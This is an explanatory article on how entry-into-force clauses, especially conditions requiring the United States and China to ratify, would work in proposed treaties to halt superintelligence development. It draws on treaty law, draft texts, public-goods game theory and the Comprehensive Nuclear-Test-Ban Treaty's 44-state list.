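# Entry-into-force conditions that require named states to ratify an AI treaty

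## How a treaty takes effect, and what AI treaty texts provide

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Signing a treaty does not usually make it binding. Most treaties contain an entry-into-force clause, which sets the conditions for the treaty to bind the states that have accepted it. Some clauses require only a certain number of acceptances, from any countries. Others also require acceptance by particular countries, so any one of those countries can keep the treaty from taking effect by not accepting it.

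Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties that would ban or limit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Most frontier AI development happens in the United States and China, so drafters have to decide whether a treaty should take effect only once both countries have ratified it, or start with whichever countries are willing to join.

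### From signature to binding law

The general rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which was adopted in 1969 and took effect in 1980. China joined it in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, though the US government accepts much of it as customary law.

Negotiators first settle a text, and governments sign it. For an important treaty, signing only signals that a government intends to go further. Each government then seeks approval at home under its own constitution and ratifies the treaty by issuing a formal document that declares its consent to be bound. ("Acceptance" and "approval" have the same effect as ratification, while "accession" lets a state that never signed join in one step.) The document takes effect when the government deposits it with whoever keeps the treaty's records, often the Secretary-General of the United Nations.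 A country whose parliament has approved the treaty does not count toward entry into force until its government makes this deposit. The treaty enters into force once the deposits satisfy its entry-into-force clause, commonly after a waiting period of weeks or months.

Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that it provides or that the negotiating states agree. If there is no such provision or agreement, it takes effect only when every state that took part in drawing it up and adopting it has consented to be bound. This default is very demanding, and it matters more for the AI drafts than one would expect.

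A treaty can take years to enter into force after it is signed. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, a treaty to cut their strategic nuclear arsenals, in 1991, but it took effect only in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

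A wait like that would somewhat weaken a treaty on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure how much computing went into a system. It also cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. Over four years, the time the Chemical Weapons Convention needed to enter into force, that is a factor of 3^4, or 81. If the trend held, a training run at the 10^24 cap could by then produce a system that would have needed roughly 8 × 10^25 FLOP when governments signed. The draft allows a technical body to propose a lower cap and restricts algorithmic research, but the body would not exist and the restrictions would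 not apply until the agreement was in force.

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention partly covers the interval before a treaty enters into force. A state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States did so for the statute of the International Criminal Court in a 2002 letter to the UN Secretary-General. A state that has ratified and is waiting for others has the same duty, but only as long as entry into force is not "unduly delayed". The convention does not define this delay in years. If a treaty requires named states to ratify, the duty on states that ratified early can therefore weaken while a named state withholds its ratification.

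The duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it enters into force is hard to apply to AI. Building a superintelligence after signing a ban on it would surely breach the duty, but an ordinary large training run is a less clear case. The draft by Scher and colleagues complicates the question further because it allows for AIs that already exist when the agreement enters into force. Parties could keep using these models under supervision, and any further training of them would count as "post-training", capped at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the cap for new systems. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A signatory could therefore argue with some force that training one more such model before the agreement takes effect would not defeat its purpose, and it would have a reason to hurry. Negotiators who want a freeze during this period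 would have to provide for one, for instance through provisional application, an agreement to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force.

### Approval in Washington and Beijing

In the United States, the president signs a treaty and sends it to the Senate, where the Committee on Foreign Relations considers it first and may never pass it on. Approval requires two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 votes can block a treaty when all 100 senators are present. If the Senate consents, the decision to ratify still rests with the president, who must sign and deposit the instrument of ratification and may decide not to.

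U.S. presidents conclude most international agreements without a two-thirds Senate vote, either on their own authority or with ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles by joint resolution. An AI agreement could conceivably be approved the same way, though senators would probably resist losing their two-thirds vote on a matter this important.

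China's procedure has fewer points at which a treaty can fail in public. Under the constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and the president then ratifies them in accordance with that decision. The Communist Party controls the committee, so the committee will approve a treaty that the leadership wants, though it may never consider one that the leadership has doubts about.

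A treaty on AI chips affects private property, so a state needs domestic legislation as well as consent to the treaty. Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which applied that convention to American companies, and suggest that the US government could use eminent domain to take chips from private owners in return for compensation. The convention had taken effect in 1997. Their draft treaty gives each party 120 days from entry into force to find and consolidate its larger clusters of AI chips. A government that passed its law as late as the United States did would be in breach long before the law was passed, so the legislation would have to be ready at about the time the government deposits its instrument of ratification.

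### The kinds of condition

The simplest arrangement is a bilateral treaty, which takes effect only when both states consent to it, so either can delay it. New START, the arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, entered into force in February 2011 when the two governments exchanged their instruments of ratification.

When a treaty involves more than two states, negotiators must specify how many states, or which ones, have to ratify it before it takes effect. Under a count threshold, the treaty takes effect once a set number of states have ratified, whichever they are, so no single state can block it if enough others are willing. Under a named-state condition, the treaty cannot take effect until particular states have ratified. The text may list these states by name or identify them by a fixed criterion. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, requires ratification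 by all 44 states listed in its Annex 2.

A share threshold requires the ratifying states to hold, together, a set percentage of some quantity, such as greenhouse gas emissions or shipping tonnage. If the quantity is computing power for AI, the result is a compute-weighted threshold. A share threshold can make a state's ratification indispensable without naming the state. If the required percentage is T, a state that holds more than 100 − T percent of the total has a blocking share, because all the other states together fall short of T. At a threshold of 60 percent, for example, a state needs more than 40 percent to block entry into force alone. When a state has a blocking share, the threshold in effect requires that state to ratify, as a named-state condition would. Otherwise, it works like a count threshold in which some states' votes weigh more than others.

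Treaties often combine these devices. Any of them can also take a time element, such as a delay after the last required deposit.

### A draft that any two states could start

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a complete treaty text, including the usual closing articles. The text bans the development and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", which starts at 10^24 FLOP, and requires regulation of systems above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP. It also prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computing they use. All states may sign the treaty until it enters into force, and it is also open for accession. The Secretary-General of the United Nations is the depositary.

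Under Article XIII, paragraph 3, the treaty enters into force 60 days after the deposit of the second instrument of ratification. For each party that joins later, it takes effect on the 30th day after that party deposits its own instrument. The clause names no states, so any two ratifications are enough, which is the minimum for an agreement between states.

Malta and Uruguay could therefore bring the treaty into force. Sixty days after the later of their deposits, a moratorium worded as a global one would bind only those two countries, neither of which has frontier AI companies to restrain. Companies elsewhere could continue their work, since a treaty creates no duties for states outside it. A year later, the two parties would have to hold a conference in Geneva to review the Moratorium Threshold. They would also have to negotiate in good faith over an international agency to enforce the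 ban.

One advantage of requiring only two ratifications is that no government can veto the treaty's entry into force. Once in force, the treaty gives hesitant states an existing set of obligations to join, with yearly meetings and perhaps the beginnings of an agency. If the United States and China, the pair that matters most, were the first to ratify, Miotti's text would work as a bilateral treaty open to other states.

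But nothing in the text guarantees that order. If one small state has ratified and the United States deposits its ratification next, sixty days later the United States must stop all training above the cap, even though China is not bound. China would face the same risk if it ratified before the United States. A party may later withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition also found in arms control treaties. But a government that had stopped its own laboratories could lose a good deal of ground in those six months, after already spending time bound without its rival.

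### A US–China draft without an entry clause

The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. The draft describes a coalition led by the United States and China, which other states would join over time. Its fifteen articles cover withdrawal and revision in some detail but include no clause on signature, ratification or entry into force.

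Several duties nevertheless run from the day of entry into force. Within 120 days each party must locate every chip cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip; sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025), move these clusters into declared facilities, and hand over a register of them. A review conference follows after three years. An appendix sets a faster pace for the biggest sites, with monitoring of all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents to begin on the first day, and it assumes that governments have been tracking large clusters since before the agreement took effect. (The same appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters, which does not fit the 120 days in the article.)

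The drafters present their text as an illustration and leave many details to annexes and later negotiation, so the missing clause is more likely an omission than a choice. If governments adopted the text as it stands, the Vienna Convention's default rule would apply, and the treaty would take effect only once every state that helped draw up and adopt the text had consented. If only the United States and China had negotiated it, the result would be the same as under a condition requiring those two states to ratify. But if they had invited twenty other governments to help draw up and adopt the text, all twenty-two would have to consent, and any one of the twenty could hold up an agreement written for the two powers.

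The draft already depends in substance on the United States and China. They are the initial members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. The council appoints the Director-General, approves challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites), and sets the budget, to which its own members contribute. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If a count threshold brought this text into force among thirty other states, nobody could appoint the Director-General or approve an inspection, and no party could lawfully begin a training run in that range. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues draw the political conclusion that no agreement would be viable unless both countries were parties. They also say that the drafters avoid a pre-emptive stand on who joins the council, which is slightly inconsistent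 with an article that names its first two members.

The withdrawal terms give both governments another reason to want the condition in writing. Withdrawal requires twelve months' notice, twice as long as in Miotti's text. During that year, the departing state must place its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under control approved by the council, or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, it can still face what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which range from cyber operations to military strikes, if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. A government that ratified early could leave only on these terms, even if its rival never joined. With an entry condition, there would be nothing to withdraw from until both had ratified.

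Once the agreement takes effect, other countries have a reason to join, because sales of AI chips between parties carry a presumption of approval and sales to non-parties a presumption of denial. But amendments take effect by consensus of the Executive Council, so a country that ratifies later accepts that two governments may change its obligations without asking for its consent again. Some parliaments would object to that, and the US Senate might also question whether its original consent covers amendments it never votes on.

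Taiwan does not fit the procedure. Its factories make most of the world's AI chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it could not deposit an instrument with the United Nations. Scher and colleagues propose an arrangement for AI similar to Taiwan's relationship with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement for AI may give inspectors the access they need, but it would not count towards any entry-into-force condition based on ratifications.

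The same draft also includes a hypothetical sequence in which ratification comes late. The American and Chinese heads of state first make a joint declaration. Their governments then exchange confidential disclosures about high-consequence AI systems and give advance notice of large training runs. They negotiate binding limits next, and reach a formal agreement only in the fourth stage. The two governments could carry out much of the early work as political commitments, without approval from the Senate or the Standing Committee. The drafters also expect that separate agreements would cover different parts of their text, so each could have its own entry-into-force condition. A treaty on reporting chip sales might reasonably start with a handful of states, while a halt to frontier training might wait until both powers ratify.

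### The multilateral version

The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has a separate text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Much of its wording matches the MIRI draft, including the 120 days for chip clusters and the three years to the first review, but the institutions differ. A new International Superintelligence Agency would serve a conference in which each party has one vote. Its Executive Council would have fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten for elected members. Most decisions would need a simple majority.

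This text also has no entry-into-force clause, and its drafters admit that they are not well-versed in international law. The default rule would work very badly here, because every government that helped adopt the text would have to consent before it bound anyone. The draft is meant for the whole world, so most governments would probably take part in the negotiation. With 150 negotiating states, the treaty would have 150 potential holdouts, more than three times the number on the test-ban treaty's list. A real conference would certainly write a clause to avoid this, but it is an open question what the clause should contain, because the agency's structure supports two different answers.

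The reserved seats suggest that the drafters expect all five permanent members to take part, but the agency could operate without them. The council's quorum is two-thirds, or ten of fifteen members, so the ten elected members could meet and approve inspections among the parties on their own if all of them attended. A modest count threshold would therefore produce a working organisation under this draft, though not under the bilateral one. That organisation would have no access to American or Chinese data centres. The treaty would also authorise its parties to act against any state that develops superintelligence, including non-parties, with military force as a last resort. It is hard to believe that a coalition of middle-sized countries would use this power against the United States or China, or that either would regard it as lawful.

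The two texts also differ on amendments. In the draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, all parties must accept changes to the main body, with no negative votes. If the council recommends a change, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. A country that ratifies can still refuse new obligations for itself, but it can also block them for every other party, so a treaty that began easily among willing states could become hard to change as it grew.

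### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have negotiated one AI treaty with its own entry-into-force clause, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. The convention commits its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democratic institutions. It does not cap training or ban superintelligence.

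Its condition is a count threshold with a quota. Five signatories must consent to be bound, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. Ten signatories signed on the opening day, including the United States, Israel, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Seven of the ten were member states, enough to meet both requirements, but signatures alone do not count toward either.

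The quota ties the convention to its sponsor, the Council of Europe, without giving any single country a veto, since any three of the 46 members are enough. The European Union is not a member state, so its consent counts toward the five required but not toward the three that must come from members. The same would be true of American consent. Such a clause suits a treaty whose parties mostly regulate their own conduct, because Norway can protect its residents from abusive uses of AI whether or not Japan does so too. A treaty to halt superintelligence would give its parties much less if the leading developers stayed outside, and this kind of clause would do nothing to bring them in.

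The United States and China, the two countries the superintelligence drafts focus on most, have not begun a comparable negotiation. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither government was concerned enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China on advanced AI, as Axios and Reuters reported. The United States calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

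## The argument for requiring the leading AI states to ratify first

The argument for a named-state condition in a superintelligence treaty has four premises:

1. A ban achieves little while a state capable of building superintelligence stays outside it.
2. Neither the United States nor China will bind itself before the other does.
3. A clause that makes both ratifications a condition of entry into force removes each power's fear of restraining itself alone.
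4. The delay that the clause may cause is acceptable.

Since at least the early 1990s, economists have studied how such clauses change a state's incentives, mostly for climate treaties, and some have tested the clauses in laboratory experiments. The rest of the argument relies more on judgement about AI and the two governments.

### A ban with a capable developer outside

Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years". They conclude that a halt must extend to all countries.

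These are estimates of the time needed to catch up with the current frontier, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. The gap was also measured during a race and may change once the leader stops. It could lengthen, since companies behind the frontier learn from those ahead, or shorten, if researchers and investors leave the country that has stopped. Still, on these figures, including China would make the halt last roughly four times as long, and no other single country could extend it that much.

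One could object that a partial ban is still worth having. Each state that stops large training runs reduces the number of laboratories that could make a fatal mistake, the number of powerful models that criminals could steal, and the pressure on everyone else to hurry. These benefits grow with each state that joins, just as each country that cuts its emissions slows global warming a little. If these benefits were the treaty's main purpose, it would make sense to start with whichever states were willing.

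But the drafters care most about protection from superintelligence, which exists only if every capable state abstains. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's treaty work, Scher (2025) argues that a superintelligence developed anywhere on Earth would threaten people everywhere. If five of six capable states abstain and the sixth builds it, the five bear the burdens of restraint and are still in the same danger. A smaller coalition can only delay superintelligence, and Scher regards a few months as far too little time to solve the safety problems.

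If a deal between Washington and Beijing alone would fail after a couple of years, as this reply implies, the treaty seems to need a longer list of required states. Scher and colleagues think two are enough, because together the United States and China could bring nearly every other country in. They could offer security and access to AI infrastructure, impose sanctions on reluctant countries, and suppress dangerous development if those measures failed. No coalition of other countries could plausibly do the same to the United States or China. The list can therefore be short, but only if both powers remain willing to enforce the ban on their own allies and trading partners, possibly for decades.

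### Why neither power would go first

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who previously led Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, considers both governments' incentives in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). If American laboratories slowed down while China continued at full speed, she writes, Washington could lose a strategic advantage in what may be the century's most consequential technology. If Beijing restrained Chinese developers while believing that American laboratories were secretly advancing, it would have every reason to defect. Restraint is rational for either government only when it is confident that the other is restrained too.

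That reasoning fits ordinary weapons better than it fits superintelligence. A nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over opponents, but a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would kill its owner as well. Scher therefore calls the technology "self-destructive". A government that fully believed him would expect to gain nothing by winning the race, so it should be willing to stop regardless of what its rival did.

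Few governments are likely to be that certain. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. A government that accepts this figure has a strong reason to want everyone to stop, but it must also consider the 90 percent chance that a rival who continues will survive, perhaps with an enormous lead.

Even a fully convinced government would lose something by stopping alone, because the proposed bans also cover AI far weaker than superintelligence. Scher and colleagues list two models above their proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. A state that stopped alone would give up the commercial and military uses of better models while its rival kept them, and it would still be in danger if the rival went on to build superintelligence.

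Neither government has yet faced this choice, so the evidence is mostly reasoning about incentives. But the premise only has to hold for treaties. A government can restrain its own companies with domestic rules and drop those rules if a rival pulls ahead. Leaving a treaty that requires a year's notice and the surrender of chip clusters is much harder.

Wagman argues that the two governments could reach an agreement despite their distrust, and without sharing values, as long as both want to avoid losing control of AI. They could agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which development steps to slow or pause when those signs appeared. She wants the slowdown or pause to apply before a dangerous capability exists, so both governments would have to commit while they still disagreed about how close the danger was.

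### Six states and a threshold

Economists call this kind of restraint a public good because every state benefits from it, including those that do not restrain themselves. A small example shows how an entry-into-force clause can change what states do.

Suppose there are six states. A state that restrains itself loses 10 but gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 3. If only one state restrains itself, it ends up with 3 − 10 = −7. Whatever the others do, a state that doesn't restrain itself avoids losing 10 and gives up a benefit of only 3. Without an agreement, no state restrains itself and each gets 0. If all six did, each would get 6 × 3 − 10 = 8.

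*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) summarises the standard theory of how far a voluntary agreement can close this gap. No institution can force sovereign countries to join, so the agreement has to be stable on its own, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Most models also assume that members choose their policy together to maximise their joint payoff.

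In the example, only an agreement of four states passes this test. Three members would get 9 − 10 = −1 each, so they would not bother. Four members get 12 − 10 = 2 each, and the two outsiders get 12 each. If one of the four left, the other three would give up and the leaver would fall from 2 to 0. An agreement of five would break up, because each member would get 5 by staying and 12 by leaving. With four members, the six states get 32 in total, compared with 48 if all six joined.

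With sixty states and the same numbers, the stable agreement would still have only four members. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012) note in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* that models of this type, including an influential 1994 model by the economist Scott Barrett, usually predict small coalitions that achieve little.

Now suppose that the treaty takes effect only if all six states ratify. If one stays out, the other five are not bound, so it can't benefit from their restraint. It chooses between 8 with the treaty and 0 without it, so it ratifies. It also doesn't risk the −7 from going first, since its duties begin only when everyone else's do.

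A clause that requires four ratifications also removes the danger. If three states have ratified, a fourth gains 2 by joining them. But every state would rather be one of the two outsiders, who get 12 each, so each has a reason to wait for four others to ratify. McEvoy's experiment on this behaviour, in *Not It*, found that people hurried to opt out of a coalition more often when the reward for staying outside was larger.

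*Creating a good atmosphere* (Black, Levi and de Meza, 1993) applied this reasoning to a treaty on greenhouse gases. It found that the best ratification level did not change much with circumstances, and that a large number of countries could even improve a treaty's prospects. In practice, a state also does not know how willing the others are to ratify. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) presents minimum participation rules as a response to this uncertainty. Under such a rule, a government can ratify before it knows who will follow, because the treaty does not bind it unless enough others ratify.

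States with a reason to free-ride may still agree to a clause that stops them, depending on what each state knows when it chooses the rule. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models this choice as a game in which the players set the minimum number before they decide whether to join. If a state has no idea whether it will end up inside or outside the treaty, a rule of four gives it a two-thirds chance of a payoff of 2 and a one-third chance of 12, or 5.33 on average. A rule of six gives it 8 for certain, so it prefers the stricter rule. A state that is confident of staying outside prefers the rule of four, which gives it 12.

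### States that differ

In the simplest models, all countries are identical, so only the number that join matters. Named-state conditions exist because countries differ, and the theory offers less support for conditions of this kind.

Suppose that restraint costs one of the six states 20 instead of 10. If all six must join, that state would get 18 − 20 = −2 by joining, so it refuses and everyone gets 0. Without the requirement, the other five could have gone ahead and received 5 each, while the holdout received 15. The requirement therefore loses the six states a total of 40. Including the reluctant state would also have been inefficient, because its restraint costs 20 and gives the six states a combined benefit of only 18.

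The other five states could pay the reluctant state to join, and the strict rule lowers the payment needed. If the alternative is no treaty, the reluctant state needs just over 2 to be better off, or about 0.40 from each of the others. If the other five would go ahead without it, it would want 17 to give up its free ride, which is more than the 15 they would gain from its joining. But the strict rule also gives the reluctant state leverage. The other five stand to gain 40 between them, and it can hold out for a large part of that. China or the United States could similarly demand concessions on export controls or Taiwan in return for ratifying.

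States with this leverage can also use it earlier, when negotiators write the clause. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) models unequal countries that choose the participation rule themselves. Full participation would be efficient in the model, but a country with enough bargaining power can sometimes secure a rule that lets it stay out. A survey of climate negotiators, *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to prefer large membership requirements. In an AI negotiation, states with little AI to restrain might push for a long list of required states, while a powerful state might try to keep its own name off it.

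The United States and China would each find it hard to stay off the list of named states, because each would insist that the other be on it. A country just behind them is more likely to try. It could support a clause naming those two and then keep developing AI outside the treaty.

Harstad's *Flexible Integration* compares rigid cooperation, in which everyone takes part or nobody does, with flexible cooperation among the willing. Flexible cooperation does better when the participants differ a great deal and their actions have little effect on one another. States differ enormously in how much they would lose from a ban on superintelligence, which favours flexibility, but a single state that developed it could kill everyone else, which favours the rigid form.

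### Results from the laboratory

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the six-state example. They put 72 people into groups of six for 20 rounds. In each round a participant could keep a unit worth 10 or contribute it. In the simplest version, each contribution paid 4.5 to every member of the group. The group first voted openly on how many members an agreement needed, and the most popular number became the rule. Participants then decided in turn whether to join, and could see how many others had already joined. If enough people joined, those who had joined contributed automatically; otherwise nobody contributed.

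In half of the groups every contribution paid off, so the best outcome was for all six to join. These groups chose the all-six rule in 86 of 120 rounds, and the agreement formed in 82 of those rounds. They earned 87.5 percent of the maximum. Three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no minimum requirement had reached between 22 and 60.5 percent.

In the other half, contributions after the third paid nothing, so the best outcome was for three to join and three to stay out. The groups adopted the rule of three in 59 of 120 rounds, but the agreement formed in only 28 of them. They earned 68.7 percent of the maximum. Many participants refused to join even when their refusal would prevent the agreement and joining would have earned them more than no agreement. Of the 31 failures, 18 were caused by people who had voted for the rule of three. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a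 dislike of inequality. Some people would rather forgo a gain than watch others earn more by doing nothing, and governments probably feel the same about a rival.

Gerber and colleagues compared fixed rules for forming an agreement in groups of four. Some groups needed all four members to join, while others needed at least three. In a third version, groups that failed to get all four could try again with three. If everyone joined, each member earned 1.6 times their starting money. If only three joined, they each earned 1.2 times their starting money and the fourth person earned 2.2 times. The three-member rule produced slightly fewer agreements than the all-four rule, even though a single refusal could not block an agreement under it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earnings were highest in the two versions that began by requiring all four.

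The two experiments produced different results on inequality. Gerber and colleagues found that a substantial proportion of groups accepted a free rider and went ahead with three contributors, which suggests that few participants disliked inequality very strongly. But in both experiments, requiring everyone to take part worked well when everyone's contribution was useful.

It is unclear how far this result applies to treaties. McEvoy and colleagues also tested unequal returns, with half of each group receiving 5 per contribution and the other half 4. The all-six rule still succeeded in 37 of 40 rounds. But even the low earners gained 14 from a full agreement, so nobody was in the position of the state with a cost of 20. The participants also had 20 chances to learn, while governments may get only one, and they lost only a few minutes when a round failed, while governments could lose several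 years.

Cheating was also impossible, because anyone who joined a successful agreement contributed automatically, whereas a state that ratifies a ban can break it in secret. An entry condition ensures that the United States and China take on their duties at the same time, but it doesn't show either government whether the other is complying. The fear of restraining oneself alone therefore remains after ratification. Only verification can address it, and Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible. She would settle for making cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice. A named-state condition is useful alongside such measures but is a poor substitute for them.

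A less obvious weakness of an all-four rule is that it is also an equilibrium for no state to join, as Gerber and colleagues point out. If a government expects its rival to refuse, its own ratification changes nothing, so it may as well wait. The condition makes it safe to ratify first but gives neither power a reason to do so. In theory, waiting is no easier than ratifying, but in the United States it is much easier, because a president would have to win the Senate's approval for a treaty that may never take effect.

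### When the benefit needs every state

All of this assumes that each additional member brings some benefit. Suppose instead that restraint is worth 18 to each state if all six abstain, and nothing otherwise. Each state still gives up 10 by abstaining. The table compares the two cases.

| States that abstain | Payoffs if benefits grow with each member | Payoffs if all six must abstain |
|---|---|---|
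| One | −7 for that state, 3 for the others | −10 for that state, 0 for the others |
| Four | 2 for members, 12 for outsiders | −10 for members, 0 for outsiders |
| Five | 5 for members, 15 for the outsider | −10 for members, 0 for the outsider |
| All six | 8 each | 8 each |

A state no longer has a reason to free-ride, because if the other five restrain themselves, it gets 8 by joining them and 0 by staying out. The only remaining obstacle is its fear that another state will fail to join. Without an entry condition, a state that restrains itself gains on average only if the chance that all five others do the same is above 10/18, or about 56 percent. If it thinks each of the others is 90 percent likely to restrain itself, independently, that chance is 59 percent and it barely gains. At 85 percent each, the chance is 44 percent, so it stays out.

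With an all-six condition, the state gets either 8 or 0, so it can ratify without any such calculation. A threshold of four would be dangerous here because four states could ratify, be bound, and lose 10 each while the other two carried on as before.

The reluctant state with a cost of 20 still refuses here, and everyone still gets 0. But this time the condition has not blocked a useful agreement, because an agreement among the other five would have left each of them with −10. When a ban works only if every capable state abstains, requiring all of them to ratify gives up no benefit that a weaker clause could have secured.

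This holds only for states whose abstention matters. If one of the six could not build superintelligence in any case, requiring it to ratify would only add another possible veto. The experiment by McEvoy and colleagues offers slight evidence that requiring extra members can block an agreement. In some rounds, the groups required all six members to join even though only three contributions were worthwhile. The agreement formed in all 12 of these rounds when returns were equal, but in only 10 of 19 when returns were unequal and some members had little to gain. A list for a superintelligence treaty should therefore include only the states that could undermine the ban, even if others would like to be on it for prestige.

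The real case lies somewhere between the two columns. MIRI's estimates imply that a halt by one or two powers would gain some time, so smaller agreements have some value. How much depends largely on what safety researchers could do with that time.

### The delay

Delaying a treaty until the United States and China ratify it does little harm if the treaty would protect almost nobody without them. But supporters of this condition have to allow for a long wait. The nuclear test-ban treaty, which requires ratification by a much longer list of states, is still not in force after 30 years, and AI may change beyond recognition in three years.

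Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to limit developers to the same capability. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100 chips would shrink to fewer than two after two years of waiting, and to less than one after three. At some point inspectors would have to monitor consumer computers, which may be impossible and which Scher and colleagues would consider wrong in any case.

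Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Wagman notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to accelerating AI-assisted AI development when he called for a slower pace in September 2026. If AI speeds up AI research, the same wait would allow more progress than the past trend suggests.

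By the time the United States and China ratify, the treaty might also no longer address the main danger. The draft by Scher and colleagues mostly limits training, but once somebody has trained a system that is dangerous to run, governments must also control its use, which requires far more intrusive inspection. AI chips will also have spread further by then, and states may have built secret facilities.

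This is a strong reason to hurry, but less clearly a reason to drop the condition. AI would advance just as fast in the United States and China even if thirty other states had a treaty in force between them. The condition wastes time only if a weaker clause would have brought the two powers in sooner, or if the smaller treaty would have done a lot of good by itself.

Whether the condition is worthwhile depends partly on the value of a treaty without the two powers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a ban that includes both powers is worth 100 and a treaty without them is worth 5. Suppose also that under an ordinary count threshold there is a 10 percent chance that both join, and that the smaller treaty takes effect otherwise. The expected value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5. The condition rules out the smaller treaty, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that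 both powers ratify from 10 percent to more than 14.5 percent. That increase seems modest if fear of going first is what holds them back. If the smaller treaty were worth 40, the chance would have to exceed 46 percent.

The premise about delay therefore depends on the premise about going first. If neither power will ratify before the other, dropping the condition would not bind either of them sooner, and the condition delays only the agreement among the remaining states. If one of them would have ratified first, perhaps because its leaders had become convinced that superintelligence would kill them too, the condition could do real damage. That government would be free to keep racing until its rival ratified, even though it had been ready to stop.

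## The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and its list of 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, whatever their size or purpose. Governments negotiated it in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996, and 188 states have signed it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because 44 listed states must ratify it first and nine of them have not. It is probably the best-known example of a named-state condition failing. It also tests two premises of the argument for including such a condition in an AI treaty: that the condition removes states' fear of ratifying first, and that the delay is acceptable.

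### How the list was drawn up

Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after every state in Annex 2 has deposited its instrument of ratification, but no earlier than two years after the treaty opened for signature. To be listed, a state had to be a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996, and to have formally taken part in that year's session. It also had to appear in one of two tables published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), one for countries with nuclear power reactors and the other for countries with research reactors.

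These criteria produced an odd list. Bangladesh, Colombia and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) are on it because each had a research reactor and a seat at the conference. The treaty can take effect without New Zealand, which had a seat but no reactor, or the Czech Republic, which had reactors but no seat. The requirement of formal participation left out Yugoslavia, which the conference had barred during the Yugoslav wars. It also left out Iraq, because the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to be able to hold up the treaty.

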